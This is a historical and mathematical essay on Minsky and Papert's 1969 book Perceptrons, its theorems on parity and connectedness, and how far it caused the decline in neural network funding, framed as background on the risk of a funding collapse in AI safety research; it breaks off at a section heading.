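# The 1969 Perceptrons critique, the AI winter, and the risk of a funding collapse in AI safety research

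## The perceptron, its backers and the usual account of its fall

In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Perceptrons*, a mathematics book about an early kind of neural network. A neural network is a machine loosely modeled on nerve cells that learns to sort patterns from examples instead of following a program written for the task. Minsky and Papert proved that simple machines of this kind cannot do certain things, or can do them only at enormous size. Many people in artificial intelligence (AI) blame the book for ending the first wave of neural network research and starting an "AI winter", a period of sharply reduced funding and interest.

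In the usual account, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and the US Navy announced the perceptron in 1958 amid talk of thinking machines. Minsky and Papert then showed why it could do far less than newspapers had predicted, and neural networks went unfunded for over a decade. *The Perceptron* (2026), from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc), describes the critique as triggering both the first AI winter and a loss of funding for neural networks. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, told the story as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one building models of the mind from imitation neurons and the other from computer programs. When "Lord DARPA" arrives with the largest coffers in the kingdom, the jealous programming sister sends Minsky and Papert to kill her rival, like the huntsman in Snow White. Papert rejected that role but did not claim to be entirely innocent.

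### How a perceptron learns

A perceptron adds up weighted evidence from its input and answers yes if the sum passes a threshold. In the simplest case the input is a grid of points, each lit or dark. Every point has a weight, a number that is positive if light there counts toward a yes and negative if it counts against. Write x₁ = 1 if the first point is lit and 0 if it is dark, w₁ for its weight, and so on up to n points, with θ for the threshold. The machine answers yes when

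w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ.

Learning means changing the weights after mistakes. Let t be the correct answer and o the machine's answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. After each picture, every weight changes by

Δwᵢ = η(t − o)xᵢ,

where η is a small fixed step. A correct answer changes nothing. After a wrong no, the weight of every lit point goes up by η; after a wrong yes, it goes down by η. Dark points keep their weights.

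In a small example, the machine's input is a strip of four points, its threshold is 0, and each correction changes the weights of the lit points by 0.2. It should answer yes to a bar of light on the right half (points 3 and 4) and no to a bar on the left half (points 1 and 2). With the starting weights below, the right bar gives −0.3 + 0.1 = −0.2, so the machine wrongly answers no. The correction raises both weights, and the same bar now gives 0.2, a yes. The left bar then gives 0.1, so the machine wrongly answers yes, and a second correction lowers that sum to −0.3, a no.

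| Weights | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| After the wrong no | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| After the wrong yes | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

The machine now gets both bars right. It has not grasped "right-hand side", however: a single dot on point 3 still gets a no.

Rosenblatt's own design had an extra stage. Light sensors fed a bank of "association units", each of which fired when enough of the sensors wired to it were active. The association units then fed a response unit that gave the answer. The wiring from sensors to association units was random and fixed, and only the weights on the last stage could change. People therefore call this a single-layer network, while a multilayer network has two or more layers of adjustable weights.

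The perceptron convergence theorem was the result that excited people. Rosenblatt (1962) stated it in *Principles of Neurodynamics* for any set of patterns that are each shown repeatedly. If some setting of the weights classifies all of them correctly, then correcting errors will reach such a setting after a finite number of steps, whatever the starting weights. Minsky later told the *New Yorker* writer Jeremy Bernstein that he had not believed this at first, and that he greatly admired Rosenblatt for guessing it.

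The "if" is an important condition. Rosenblatt showed in the same book that a perceptron with one association unit for every possible picture could learn any classification, but he said such a machine was of little practical interest. With 400 on-off sensors it would need 2⁴⁰⁰ association units, a 121-digit number. For machines of realistic size, he proved that once the patterns outnumber the association units, there is always some way of sorting them that the machine cannot learn. The theorem also gives little indication of how long learning takes (Rosenblatt thought the known upper limits were poor estimates), and it does not cover pictures outside the training set.

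### The Navy's machine and ARPA's programs

Rosenblatt took his doctorate in psychology at Cornell University in 1956 and joined the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, where he first described the perceptron in 1957. He was trying to explain how brains work. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) asked in what form a brain stores information and how that information affects recognition. He answered that memory lies in the connections between cells, not in coded pictures of what the animal has seen. Four years later he still insisted that a perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model", which engineers were free to borrow from if they found it useful.

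The Mark I, the room-sized machine Rosenblatt's group built in Buffalo, had 400 light sensors, 512 association units and eight response units. Its adjustable weights were electrical resistors turned by small motors. Most of the money came from the Office of Naval Research (ONR), the Navy's agency for funding science, which had backed the project since July 1957. An Air Force center also helped with the Mark I. Other groups soon took up the idea, and Minsky and Papert later put the number experimenting with it at "perhaps as many as a hundred", in a passage that *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) reprints.

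By then Minsky opposed Rosenblatt's approach. The two had attended the same New York high school, and by the late 1950s their arguments at conferences drew an audience. Minsky favored symbolic AI, which programs computers to manipulate symbols by explicit rules. From the early 1960s symbolic AI had a much richer patron in the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a new research arm of the Defense Department and the "Lord DARPA" of Papert's tale. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that by some reports ARPA spent more on AI than all other funders worldwide combined. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, and ARPA gave it to well-connected groups without requiring them to compete formally or promise results.

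The Office of Naval Research and the Air Force supported Minsky's own early work at MIT, so the quarrel was not quite one between Navy-funded neural network research and ARPA-funded symbolic AI. But by the mid-1960s the symbolic laboratories plainly had richer backers.

### What happened in July 1958

Rosenblatt and Marshall Yovits, who managed the grant at ONR, announced the project at a press event in Washington in July 1958. No perceptron had been built yet, so Rosenblatt simulated one on an IBM 704, a $2 million computer belonging to the Weather Bureau. The computer received pictures of squares placed at random on the left or right of a field, and it identified the correct side in 97 of 100 trials. Rosenblatt told reporters that it had learned the difference after thirty or forty squares, almost as a child would.

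The task was easier than it sounds because a perceptron of this type compared pictures by how many lit points they shared. It did not need to recognize a square, and a triangle in the same place would have worked too. The simulation also came before the error-correction rule and its theorem, which date from 1960. In the 1958 paper, Rosenblatt was still working with schemes in which activity alone strengthened association units.

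Later writers often confuse the announcement with the machine. For example, Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* applies a *New York Times* headline of July 13, 1958 to the room-sized Mark I. The Mark I had its own press demonstration on June 23, 1960, according to SNAC's archive listing *Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, Inc. MARK I Perceptron press conference records, 1960*.

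People remember the *Times* report, which said the Navy had revealed "the embryo of an electronic computer" that it expected to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and "be conscious of its existence". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes the sentence early in her account in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), and The Open University's *From boom to bust* also quotes it. A second *Times* piece that week said Rosenblatt had predicted perceptrons that would recognize people and call out their names and, after one more difficult step, translate speech.

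Rosenblatt was unhappy with the coverage. In the preface to his 1962 book he compared the popular press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and picked out a headline from Tulsa, Oklahoma about a Frankenstein monster designed by the Navy. He blamed the press only in part for the hostility to his program. His list of reasons began with the lack of mathematical rigor in his own early reports, and he thought perhaps the most important reason was that critics mistook a theory of the brain for a piece of engineering.

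### Did Rosenblatt oversell it?

One of Rosenblatt's critics, a scientist whom Pamela McCorduck quoted anonymously in her 1979 history of AI, called him "a press agent's dream". It is hard to blame the press's claims about the perceptron entirely on careless reporters. Writing in his own laboratory's magazine that summer, Rosenblatt (1958) announced that "we are now about to witness the birth of such a machine", meaning one that could perceive and identify its surroundings without human training or control. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* also attributes to him, and not just to the Navy, the claim that it would be possible to build brains that were conscious of their existence.

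Rosenblatt's defenders can point to other statements. When the *New Yorker* asked him in 1958 what the perceptron could not do, he said, "Love. Hope. Despair." Dobson and Mosteirin (2025) reprint that exchange in *perceptron*, a book of poems and documents about him, along with a sober answer from 1960 in which he declined to say whether any way of learning was better than the human one. In his 1962 book he stated plainly that his simple machines could not carry their learning over to new situations or break a complicated scene into parts. Yovits thought the complaints about publicity were unfair. He later told an interviewer that a government agency has to tell the public what it is paying for, and that ONR had welcomed the attention.

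On this evidence, Rosenblatt oversold the perceptron in 1958. But he also described its main weaknesses in print seven years before Minsky and Papert's book came out, so his readers didn't need the book to learn that the machine had limits.

Overselling alone is also a weak explanation for the loss of funding, because supporters of symbolic AI oversold their work too. Haigh quotes Herbert Simon, a founder of symbolic AI, saying in 1960 that in much less than 25 years machines would be able to take over every human function in organizations. Minsky predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. ARPA kept funding symbolic AI through the 1960s anyway. If inflated promises did hurt neural networks, something else must have made them more vulnerable than symbolic AI.

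### Three claims in one story

People who tell the usual story disagree about what collapsed and when. IISc describes a collapse in neural network research, while the Open University describes budgets falling across almost all AI that relied on the US government. *A brief history of AI* (2021) places the major cuts in the late 1960s, which leaves a book published in 1969 very little time to have caused them. Mitchell says the good years lasted into the early 1970s. It helps to split the story into claims that could be true or false separately.

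1. **Funding fell.** This needs a field, a country and a period. The fall in neural network research in the United States from the mid-1960s to the early 1980s (the "neural network decline" from here on) is one thing, and a slump in AI as a whole is another. Haigh, for instance, doubts that there was any general AI winter in the 1970s.

2. **The book caused the fall.** Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht call this the "dominant narrative" in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), and they report Minsky and Papert's reply of 1988, that perceptron work had already slowed by 1969 for lack of new results. The reply comes from interested parties. Papert admitted that there had been "some hostility" behind the book, and that he and Minsky had been partly driven by the sight of money and effort going into what they thought misguided applications. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran has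 a third view. He argues that the official reading of the debate, on which neural networks had to be abandoned, was a product of symbolic AI's rise to authority and control over resources. If so, the book may have mattered mainly because of who was in a position to use it.

3. **The same conditions would produce the same result elsewhere.** The conditions people usually name are inflated promises, a sharp critique and dependence on a few funders. Even if all of them were present in 1969 and the book did do the damage, one case cannot show which of them mattered, or whether a field with different sponsors would have come through.

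The last claim is the one that bears on AI safety research, which aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. The field includes alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside them), evaluation (testing them for dangerous abilities and behavior) and related work on governance. People ask whether what happened to the perceptron could happen to this field because they suspect that it, too, depends on bold claims about the future and a few funders, and that it might lose most of its funding after one persuasive attack.

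## What the book proved, and what it left unproved

*Perceptrons* proved theorems only about machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. The theorems establish what such a machine can compute at any setting of those weights, however long it trains. Minsky and Papert also gave an opinion about networks with more layers, and they labeled it as one. People often remember the book as a proof that neural networks do not work, and much of the quarrel over it comes from readers who confused the opinion with the theorems.

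### Predicates and their order

In the book's vocabulary, a predicate is a yes-or-no question about a figure, such as "is it convex?" or "is it all one piece?" The figure is a set of lit points on a grid, which Minsky and Papert call the retina. A partial predicate is a simpler yes-or-no test that feeds into the decision, as Rosenblatt's association units did. Write φ₁(X), φ₂(X) and so on for the results of these tests on a figure X, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and α₁, α₂ and so on for their weights. The perceptron answers yes when

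α₁φ₁(X) + α₂φ₂(X) + … > θ.

Minsky and Papert (1969) point out in *Perceptrons* that this definition isn't useful without some restriction on the partial predicates. If they can be as complicated as you like, one of them can compute the whole answer by itself. So the book mostly restricts how many points each one may depend on. The order of a predicate is the smallest number k such that a perceptron can compute it from partial predicates that each depend on at most k points. The four-point machine that learned to tell a right-hand bar from a left-hand one used partial predicates that each depended on a single point, so that task has order 1.

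Convexity shows why order is interesting. A figure is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. We can check this by looking for two lit points with a dark midpoint. If there are none, the figure is convex. Each test depends on only three points, so convexity has order at most 3, however large the retina is. A property of the whole figure can therefore be decided from small pieces of local evidence. Minsky and Papert wanted to know which other properties are like this.

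### Exclusive-or

The best-known function that an order-1 perceptron cannot compute is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two points is lit. Each of the four possible inputs puts a condition on the weights.

| Points lit | Correct answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | 0 ≤ θ |
| First only | Yes | w₁ > θ |
| Second only | Yes | w₂ > θ |
| Both | No | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least as large as θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any that do.

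A second layer, with two "hidden" units between the input and the output, solves the problem. Unit A fires when x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, which means at least one point is lit. Unit B fires when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, which means both are. The output unit fires when A − B > 0.5, which means exactly one point is lit. In that case, only A fires and the difference is 1. If both points are lit, or neither, the difference is 0.

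All of this was already known in 1969. J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or in a 1961 review to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks. He added that extra layers would remove those limits, but that nobody had found a general way to train them. A perceptron like Rosenblatt's, with its bank of association units, can in fact compute exclusive-or. One partial predicate that fires when both points are lit is enough, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is positive exactly when one point is lit. Exclusive-or therefore has order 2, which is only a minor obstacle. The damaging result concerned larger numbers of points.

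### Parity, step by step

Parity extends exclusive-or to n points by testing whether the number of lit points is odd. Its order is n, so at least one partial predicate has to depend on every point of the retina. Minsky and Papert published the proof in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967), two years before the book came out.

1. Any partial predicate on k points equals a weighted sum of "masks", tests that fire when every point in some chosen set is lit. For instance, "point 1 is lit and point 2 is dark" is x₁ − x₁x₂. So a perceptron of order k can work entirely with masks of k points or fewer.

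2. Parity depends only on how many points are lit, so shuffling the points never changes the correct answer. If some weights work, they still work after any shuffle. Add up the sums from all the shuffles and the total still falls on the correct side of the threshold, but now all masks of the same size carry the same weight. This is a case of the group invariance theorem, which covers any group of rearrangements that leaves a predicate unchanged.

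3. Suppose m points are lit. The number of masks of size j that fire is the number of ways to choose j points out of m: m for single points, m(m − 1)/2 for pairs, and in general a polynomial in m of degree j. The whole sum, less the threshold, is therefore a polynomial P(m) of degree at most k.

4. P(m) must be positive when m is odd and must not be positive when m is even. (A tiny shift in the threshold turns any zeros into negative numbers.) So its sign changes at every step from 0 to n, which makes n changes. A polynomial of degree k can change sign at most k times, so k is at least n.

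With three points, suppose someone tries to get by with order 2. Then P is at most a quadratic, and every quadratic satisfies

P(3) − 3P(2) + 3P(1) − P(0) = 0.

Parity requires P(1) and P(3) to be positive and P(0) and P(2) to be zero or negative. That makes the left-hand side positive, which is a contradiction. Adding a mask for all three points fixes it:

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 4x₁x₂x₃

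equals 1 when one or three points are lit and 0 otherwise.

The weights in this formula, 1, −2 and 4, double in size at each step. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron built from masks cannot avoid this growth. It needs every possible mask, and for n points the weight on the largest mask must be at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ times the gap between the sums that mean yes and those that mean no. With 20 points that factor is more than 500,000, and the Mark I's retina had 400 points. Storing the weights would take more memory than listing every figure with an even number of lit points.

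Learning time grows in the same way. Each correction moves a weight by a fixed step, so Minsky and Papert estimated that the machine would need at least 2ⁿ showings of just the fully lit figure, about a million for 20 points. This makes the perceptron convergence theorem much less impressive. As Minsky and Papert note, any real machine has a finite number of possible settings and could find a correct one, if one exists, by trying them all, so a guarantee of eventual success is worth little unless learning is much faster than that. They also found that for some geometric tasks, the time to converge grows even faster than exponentially with the size of the retina.

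### Connectedness

Hardly anyone needs a machine that can tell whether a picture has an odd number of dark squares, but connectedness matters more. A figure is connected if you can get from any dark square to any other by moving between dark squares that share an edge. A machine that cannot judge this will have trouble telling one object from two, or a figure from its background.

Minsky and Papert proved that connectedness has no finite order, which means that the perceptron will fail on some retina whatever limit you set on the number of points each partial predicate can depend on. On a grid of 100 by 100 squares (with opposite edges joined to simplify the mathematics), some partial predicates would have to depend on many hundreds of points each.

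The proof is simplest for a related type of perceptron, in which each partial predicate covers only a small patch of the retina. It uses figures made of three long parallel bars, with one short link at the left end and one at the right. Each link joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar. The figure is connected only if the two links go to different outer bars, because otherwise one outer bar is left on its own.

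With both links at the top, the correct output is no. Moving the left link to the bottom connects the figure, so it must raise the sum past the threshold. Moving only the right link must do the same. No patch is wide enough to cover both ends, so moving both links raises the sum by the two amounts combined. The machine then outputs yes, even though the figure is in two pieces again. These are the same inequalities that arise for exclusive-or.

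The proof for perceptrons limited by order uses polynomials. It starts with 2m + 1 long rows of squares, with every other row fully lit, beginning with the first. The m rows in between are gaps, and the figure is connected only if every gap has at least one lit square. Averaging the perceptron's sum over all rearrangements of the squares within each gap gives a polynomial of degree at most k in y₁, …, yₘ, where k is the perceptron's order and yᵢ is the number of lit squares in gap i. Suppose yᵢ = (t − (2i − 1))², with t running through the integers from 0 to 2m. Exactly one gap is empty when t is odd and none is empty when t is even, so the perceptron's answer must alternate between yes and no. The averaged sum is then a polynomial in t of degree at most 2k that changes sign 2m times, so k must be at least m. Since a larger retina allows a larger m, the required order grows with the size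 of the retina.

An ordinary computer program can tell whether a figure is connected using very little memory. Minsky and Papert gave one that scans the retina, follows edges and keeps track of only two positions at a time. Connectedness is hard for a perceptron because a perceptron collects all its evidence at once and then only adds it up.

Another theorem in the book shows that two easy questions can combine into a hard one. Divide the retina into regions A, B and C. The question of whether more points are lit in A than in C has order 1, and so does the question of whether more are lit in B than in C. But the order of the question of whether both are true grows without limit as the regions get larger. *The And/Or Theorem for Perceptrons* (Bruce and Easdown, 1992) corrected the book's proof and established a stronger result.

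### What perceptrons can do

Papert later complained that more than half the book was "pro-perceptron", because it reported surprising things perceptrons could do. The orders of some predicates from the 1967 paper support his claim.

| Question about the figure | Order |
|---|---|
| Are more than M points lit? | 1 |
| Are exactly M points lit? | 2 |
| Is it symmetric about a line chosen in advance? | 2 |
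| Is it convex? | At most 3 |
| Is it a hollow square? | 3 |
| Is it the outline of a complete circle? | At most 4 |
| Is it connected? | Grows with the retina |
| Is the number of lit points odd? | Every point on the retina |

The hollow square is surprising because you would expect to need at least four points to check that the sides are equal. For the exact count, single points and pairs are enough to make the sum minus the threshold equal −(m − M)², where m is the number of points in the figure and M is the target number. This reaches zero only when m = M.

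But a perceptron of low order can still be impractical. Minsky and Papert warned that the number of partial predicates in their examples grew roughly as the size of the retina to the power k, where k is the order. For the Mark I, which had 400 sensors and 512 association units, order 3 would mean something like 64 million partial predicates. The thresholds were also so sharp that a little noise could upset them, and a slight change in the definition of the pattern could make it unrecognizable.

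### What Rosenblatt had already listed

A reader of Rosenblatt's 1962 book would have found much of this familiar. Rosenblatt ended his account of the simplest perceptrons with a list of their deficiencies:

- They might have to be excessively large.
- They might take too long to learn.
- They depended too much on an outside trainer to tell them when they were wrong.
- They generalized poorly. A machine that had learned circles and triangles in the upper half of its retina would have to learn them again in the lower half.
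- They could not pick out the essential parts of a complex scene.

He traced the excessive size mainly to the last problem. He gave the example of a machine that adds up a million digits. If it cannot process the digits one at a time, it needs a separate representation for every possible sequence, or 10 to the power of a million representations. A machine that could process them one at a time and keep a running total would need about 10⁸ internal states.

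The last item on the list covers what Minsky and Papert studied as connectedness. Rosenblatt called it the least understood of the current problems. At the end of his book, he counted separating a figure from its background among the "most baffling impediments" to the theory. Minsky had written in 1961 that perceptrons with random connections could probably never recognize figures made of two separate parts.

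Rosenblatt had described weaknesses he noticed in his machines, but a hopeful reader could blame them on a small budget or a poor design. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert showed that for some tasks no choice of weights would work, and they showed how fast the required resources grow with the size of the retina. This was new and good mathematics, but it did not settle what researchers should do next. Rosenblatt thought that extra layers and connections between association units could largely deal with the first four problems, and that feedback from later layers to earlier ones might be necessary for the fifth.

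### The judgment about more layers

Minsky and Papert knew that an extra layer made a big difference. In 1967 they looked at the kind of two-layer machine that the physicist Augusto Gamba had built. In these machines, each partial predicate is itself a small perceptron that can depend on the whole retina. They can easily compute parity, the worst case for a single layer. This takes n hidden units: the first fires if at least one point is lit, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output unit adds up their signals with alternating plus and minus signs. For two points, this is the exclusive-or network described above. The two-layer machine also easily answers the question about regions A, B and C.

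Minsky and Papert were nevertheless "quite certain" that this gave a misleading impression, and that properties like connectedness would remain out of reach. They conjectured that a two-layer machine for connectedness would need nearly as many hidden units as there are closed curves on the retina, an astronomical number. But they had no proof. They explained that order is no help when every hidden unit can depend on every point, and that they could not make their averaging method work on the weights inside the hidden units. They wrote that they did not understand such machines very well.

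In the book's best-known passage on the subject, near the end, Minsky and Papert praised the perceptron for its simplicity and its "intriguing learning theorem", but saw no reason to think that these virtues would carry over to machines with many layers. Their "intuitive judgement" was that the extension would prove "sterile", and they wanted further research to clarify or overturn that judgement. They allowed that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem for multilayer networks.

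Read literally, this is an invitation to prove them wrong. It is also ambiguous. The virtues they listed are mostly reasons to study something, so "sterile" could mean that multilayer networks would yield little theory, rather than that they would never be useful. But few readers were likely to consider such distinctions after more than 200 pages of mathematics, and the book's tone did not encourage them to. In the introduction, Minsky and Papert dismissed most of what others had written about perceptrons as "without scientific value", though they also insisted that they were not opposed to machines that learn.

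### The objections of Block and Widrow

H. D. Block, a Cornell mathematician who had worked closely with Rosenblatt, reviewed the book in 1970. He objected that enthusiasts would not consider its perceptron typical. People in the field, he wrote, were more interested in networks with several layers, feedback and connections within a layer. They had studied the simple version first because it showed that adaptive networks could improve at all. Block wrote that they regarded it as a "temporary handhold", but Minsky and Papert had taken it for the final structure.

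Block also thought parity and connectedness were strange tests for a model of the brain. People cannot tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. The cover of *Perceptrons* shows two patterns, one connected and one not, and it is almost impossible to see which is which. Block said Rosenblatt would have been content with a machine that came near human abilities, and would have somewhat disliked one that exceeded them.

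This answer is good on parity but weaker on connectedness. People do struggle with the patterns on the cover, but they easily see that a cup and a plate are two things. Rosenblatt had called that sort of problem baffling, so Minsky and Papert did not invent it to embarrass him.

Bernard Widrow, who led another early neural network group at Stanford, was blunter. He later told an interviewer that Minsky and Papert had defined the perceptron narrowly enough to prove it could do nothing. He respected the mathematics but found the results "pretty much irrelevant", because his group was working with much more complicated networks. But he admitted in the same interview that the group had never found a general way to train them. They could adjust the first layer if they kept the second fixed, but when both were free to change they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded".

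Widrow was right that the theorems did not apply to his networks. But neither he nor anyone else could train multilayer networks as well as single-layer ones. The field had single-layer networks with proven limits and multilayer networks that might escape those limits but were very hard to train. Someone deciding whether to carry on could reasonably have been discouraged by this, even if they did not mistake the opinion for a theorem.

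In a 1988 essay, Papert argued that AI researchers had misread the book. He and Minsky had asked what neural networks were good for. Researchers wanted to know whether the networks were good or bad, because they were looking for one mechanism that would explain all intelligence, and funders liked claims of that kind. According to Papert, this made it almost inevitable that people would treat the book as proof that neural networks were "universally bad". The book's contents mostly support him, but the remark about sterility does not, because it was a broad verdict on a whole class of machines that he and Minsky had not managed to analyze.

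### Backpropagation and what it answered

The missing training method was backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986 through the work of David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. It is a way to work out which of the earlier weights to change when a multilayer network gives a wrong answer, which is hard to tell from the output alone.

Rosenblatt had already tried something like this in 1962, under the name "back-propagating error correction". If his procedure could not fix a mistake by changing the last layer of weights, it sent error signals back to the association units at random, with set probabilities, and the units that received them changed their incoming weights. In simulations on small perceptrons learning to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, the procedure sometimes improved learning, but the network became unstable if the earlier weights changed too readily.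 He had no quantitative theory of how well the procedure worked, and his proof that it would eventually succeed had a gap in the general case.

He had to rely on chance because his units either fired or did not. A small change in an early weight usually makes no difference to the output of such a network, so it gives no clue about which way to go. Backpropagation replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, so that every small change in a weight has a small, calculable effect on the error. Take a network with inputs xᵢ, hidden units with outputs hⱼ, and one output o, where the correct answer is t. Let wᵢⱼ be the weights into the hidden units and vⱼ the weights from them to the output. With the usual S-shaped curve, the error signal at the output is

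δ = (t − o) · o(1 − o),

and the share that goes back to hidden unit j is

δⱼ = δ · vⱼ · hⱼ(1 − hⱼ).

The weights then change by Δvⱼ = ηδhⱼ and Δwᵢⱼ = ηδⱼxᵢ. This is close to Rosenblatt's rule, except that each hidden unit gets its own error signal, proportional to its influence on the output. If the output is too low, the rule strengthens units that push it up and weakens units that hold it down.

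One 1986 demonstration was a network that learned exclusive-or. Papert was not very impressed, because it had taken 2,232 presentations to learn four cases, and he wondered whether to call that smart or stupid. He and Minsky expanded on the point in a new chapter for the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*. They suggested that the neural network revival might be built on quicksand, because its examples were toy problems and no theory showed that the networks would still work at a realistic size.

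There is still no general guarantee that backpropagation will find the best weights, or even good ones, so it never supplied the convergence theorem that Minsky and Papert had asked for. But people could do without one. Today's language models are multilayer networks, and their developers train them by backpropagation at a scale that nobody contemplated in 1988. If "sterile" was a forecast about what multilayer networks could do, it was wrong, and so was the warning about quicksand.

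In a later online comment, Minsky rightly objected to the idea that backpropagation had refuted the book's theorems. He pointed out that almost all of the book is about whether suitable weights exist, which a better way of searching for weights cannot affect. A single-layer perceptron still cannot compute parity without a partial predicate that depends on every point, and the order of connectedness still grows with the size of the retina.

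Minsky went further in the same comment and made a claim that is incorrect. He thought it clear that even a multilayer network without loops would need about as many layers as the retina has points to recognize connectedness, though he admitted that he had no decent proof. In fact, a network can first compute which pairs of lit points are neighbors, then which pairs are joined by a path of up to two steps, then four, then eight. Each doubling takes two layers, one to check every possible halfway point and one to combine the results. On a retina of 100 by 100 squares, 14 doublings cover every possible path, so about thirty layers are enough, not 10,000. This simple design is hardly practical, since each doubling takes around a trillion units, but the number of units grows as the cube of the number of points and not exponentially.

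## What interviews and funding records say about when the money stopped

By the time *Perceptrons* came out in 1969, two of the three main neural network groups in the United States had already moved on to other work. The remaining group, Rosenblatt's, had failed for years to get money for bigger machines. Most of the evidence for this comes from *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), the sociologist Mikel Olazaran's doctoral thesis at Edinburgh. The thesis draws on technical papers of the period, letters, and interviews he held in the United States in the autumn of 1989 with Minsky, Widrow, four members of a group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), and two former officials of ONR, the Navy agency that paid for the perceptron. Olazaran published articles on the same material in 1993 and 1996.

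### Olazaran's idea of closure

Olazaran started from an idea of Harry Collins, a sociologist who studied disputes among physicists. Collins held that people can always interpret a scientific result in more than one way. One example is Block's reply that human beings are bad at parity too. Such an argument can in principle go on forever, but in practice it stops, and Olazaran wanted to know how. A dispute reaches closure when people stop treating it as open, whether or not the evidence has settled it. Collins compared accepted knowledge to a ship in a bottle, because once the glue is dry it is hard to believe that the ship was ever a bundle of sticks.

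The perceptron dispute interested Olazaran because it reopened after it had been settled. By his account, it was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s. He concluded that the critics won at first because they had stronger support, including ARPA, the symbolic AI laboratories and the digital computer.

Olazaran's conclusion follows partly from his method. He treats it as a rule that the winning side's technical superiority results from the closure of a controversy and so cannot cause it. Anyone who starts from that rule will tend to find that the losers lacked power. He writes that there can be only one reason Rosenblatt did not answer Minsky and Papert, which is that Rosenblatt was not powerful enough. But Rosenblatt also had no good way to train a multilayer network, which would have made any answer difficult. The dates and testimony in the thesis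 are useful even to someone who rejects the rule.

### Where the three groups went

Widrow's group at Stanford University built its machines from a unit called the Adaline. The perceptron rule compares the correct answer with the machine's yes or no. Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff instead used the weighted sum itself, before the threshold turns it into a yes or no. If s is that sum and t is the target, each weight changes by

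Δwᵢ = η(t − s)xᵢ,

so a big error leads to a big correction and a small error to a small one. Engineers know this as the least mean squares rule.

The rule still works without the threshold, so Widrow could turn to other uses for it. A weighted sum without a threshold is a filter, which radio and telephone engineers need. If the inputs come from the elements of an antenna, the rule can find weights that make the antenna less sensitive in the direction of a jamming signal. Widrow and his colleagues published on such antennas in 1967. In the second half of the 1960s, engineers at Bell Laboratories also began using adaptive filters to send data faster over telephone lines.

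Widrow told Olazaran that his enthusiasm for neural networks had already dropped by the time Hoff left, in about 1965 or 1966. He moved to antennas because that work was succeeding and neural networks frustrated him. He attributed the change mainly to his failure to train multilayer networks. Some years later, the group quietly changed what "Adaline" stood for from "adaptive linear neuron" to "adaptive linear element" because neural networks were no longer popular.

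SRI was a separate organization in nearby Menlo Park. Its project began around 1959, when Rosenblatt visited in search of engineers who could make a better adjustable weight than his motor-driven resistors. Charles Rosen and Ted Brain took up the problem with a small sum from ONR, then much more from the Army. One Army contract ran from April 1960 to May 1963 and the next from June 1963 to January 1966. These are the firmest funding dates we have for any of the three groups.

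SRI's machine, Minos, had 6,600 adjustable weights, compared with about 1,000 in the largest machine Widrow's group built. It did not do very well. In one test, the SRI group trained it on 75 slides of military map symbols. It was still making about five mistakes per round on the same slides after 75 rounds, when the slide projector broke and the group stopped the test. In its final report, in 1966, the group singled out the difficulty of handling overlapping figures, which is close to what Minsky and Papert studied as connectedness.

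Rosen remembered that money was running out and that each small improvement was harder than the last. Nils Nilsson, who did much of the group's theoretical work, thought they had gone about as far as they could. The group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI, and started planning a mobile robot called Shakey. Peter Hart, who joined in 1966, found the group already thinking about computer programs instead of networks.

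Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons, and spent much of the 1960s on a large one named Tobermory, after a talking cat in a story by Saki. Liu (2024), in *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*, describes it as a four-layer speech-recognition machine with 12,000 weights and dates it to 1961–1967. By the time it was complete, an ordinary digital computer could simulate a perceptron faster than special hardware could run one. Richard O'Brien, a Cornell colleague, remembered a grander plan, in which Tobermory would see a mouse run across the room, hear it squeak, and announce that it must be a mouse. Rosenblatt also ran experiments on transferring memories between rats and worked on a way to detect planets around other stars. He died in a boating accident in Chesapeake Bay in July 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

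| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1960 | The Army starts paying for Minos at SRI |
| About 1963 | Minsky and Papert begin their joint study of perceptrons |
| About 1965–66 | Hoff leaves Stanford, and Widrow turns to adaptive filters |
| January 1966 | SRI's second Army contract ends, and the group moves to robotics |
| 1967 | Minsky and Papert publish their proof about parity |
| 1969 | *Perceptrons* comes out |
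| July 1971 | Rosenblatt dies |

### What ONR and ARPA paid

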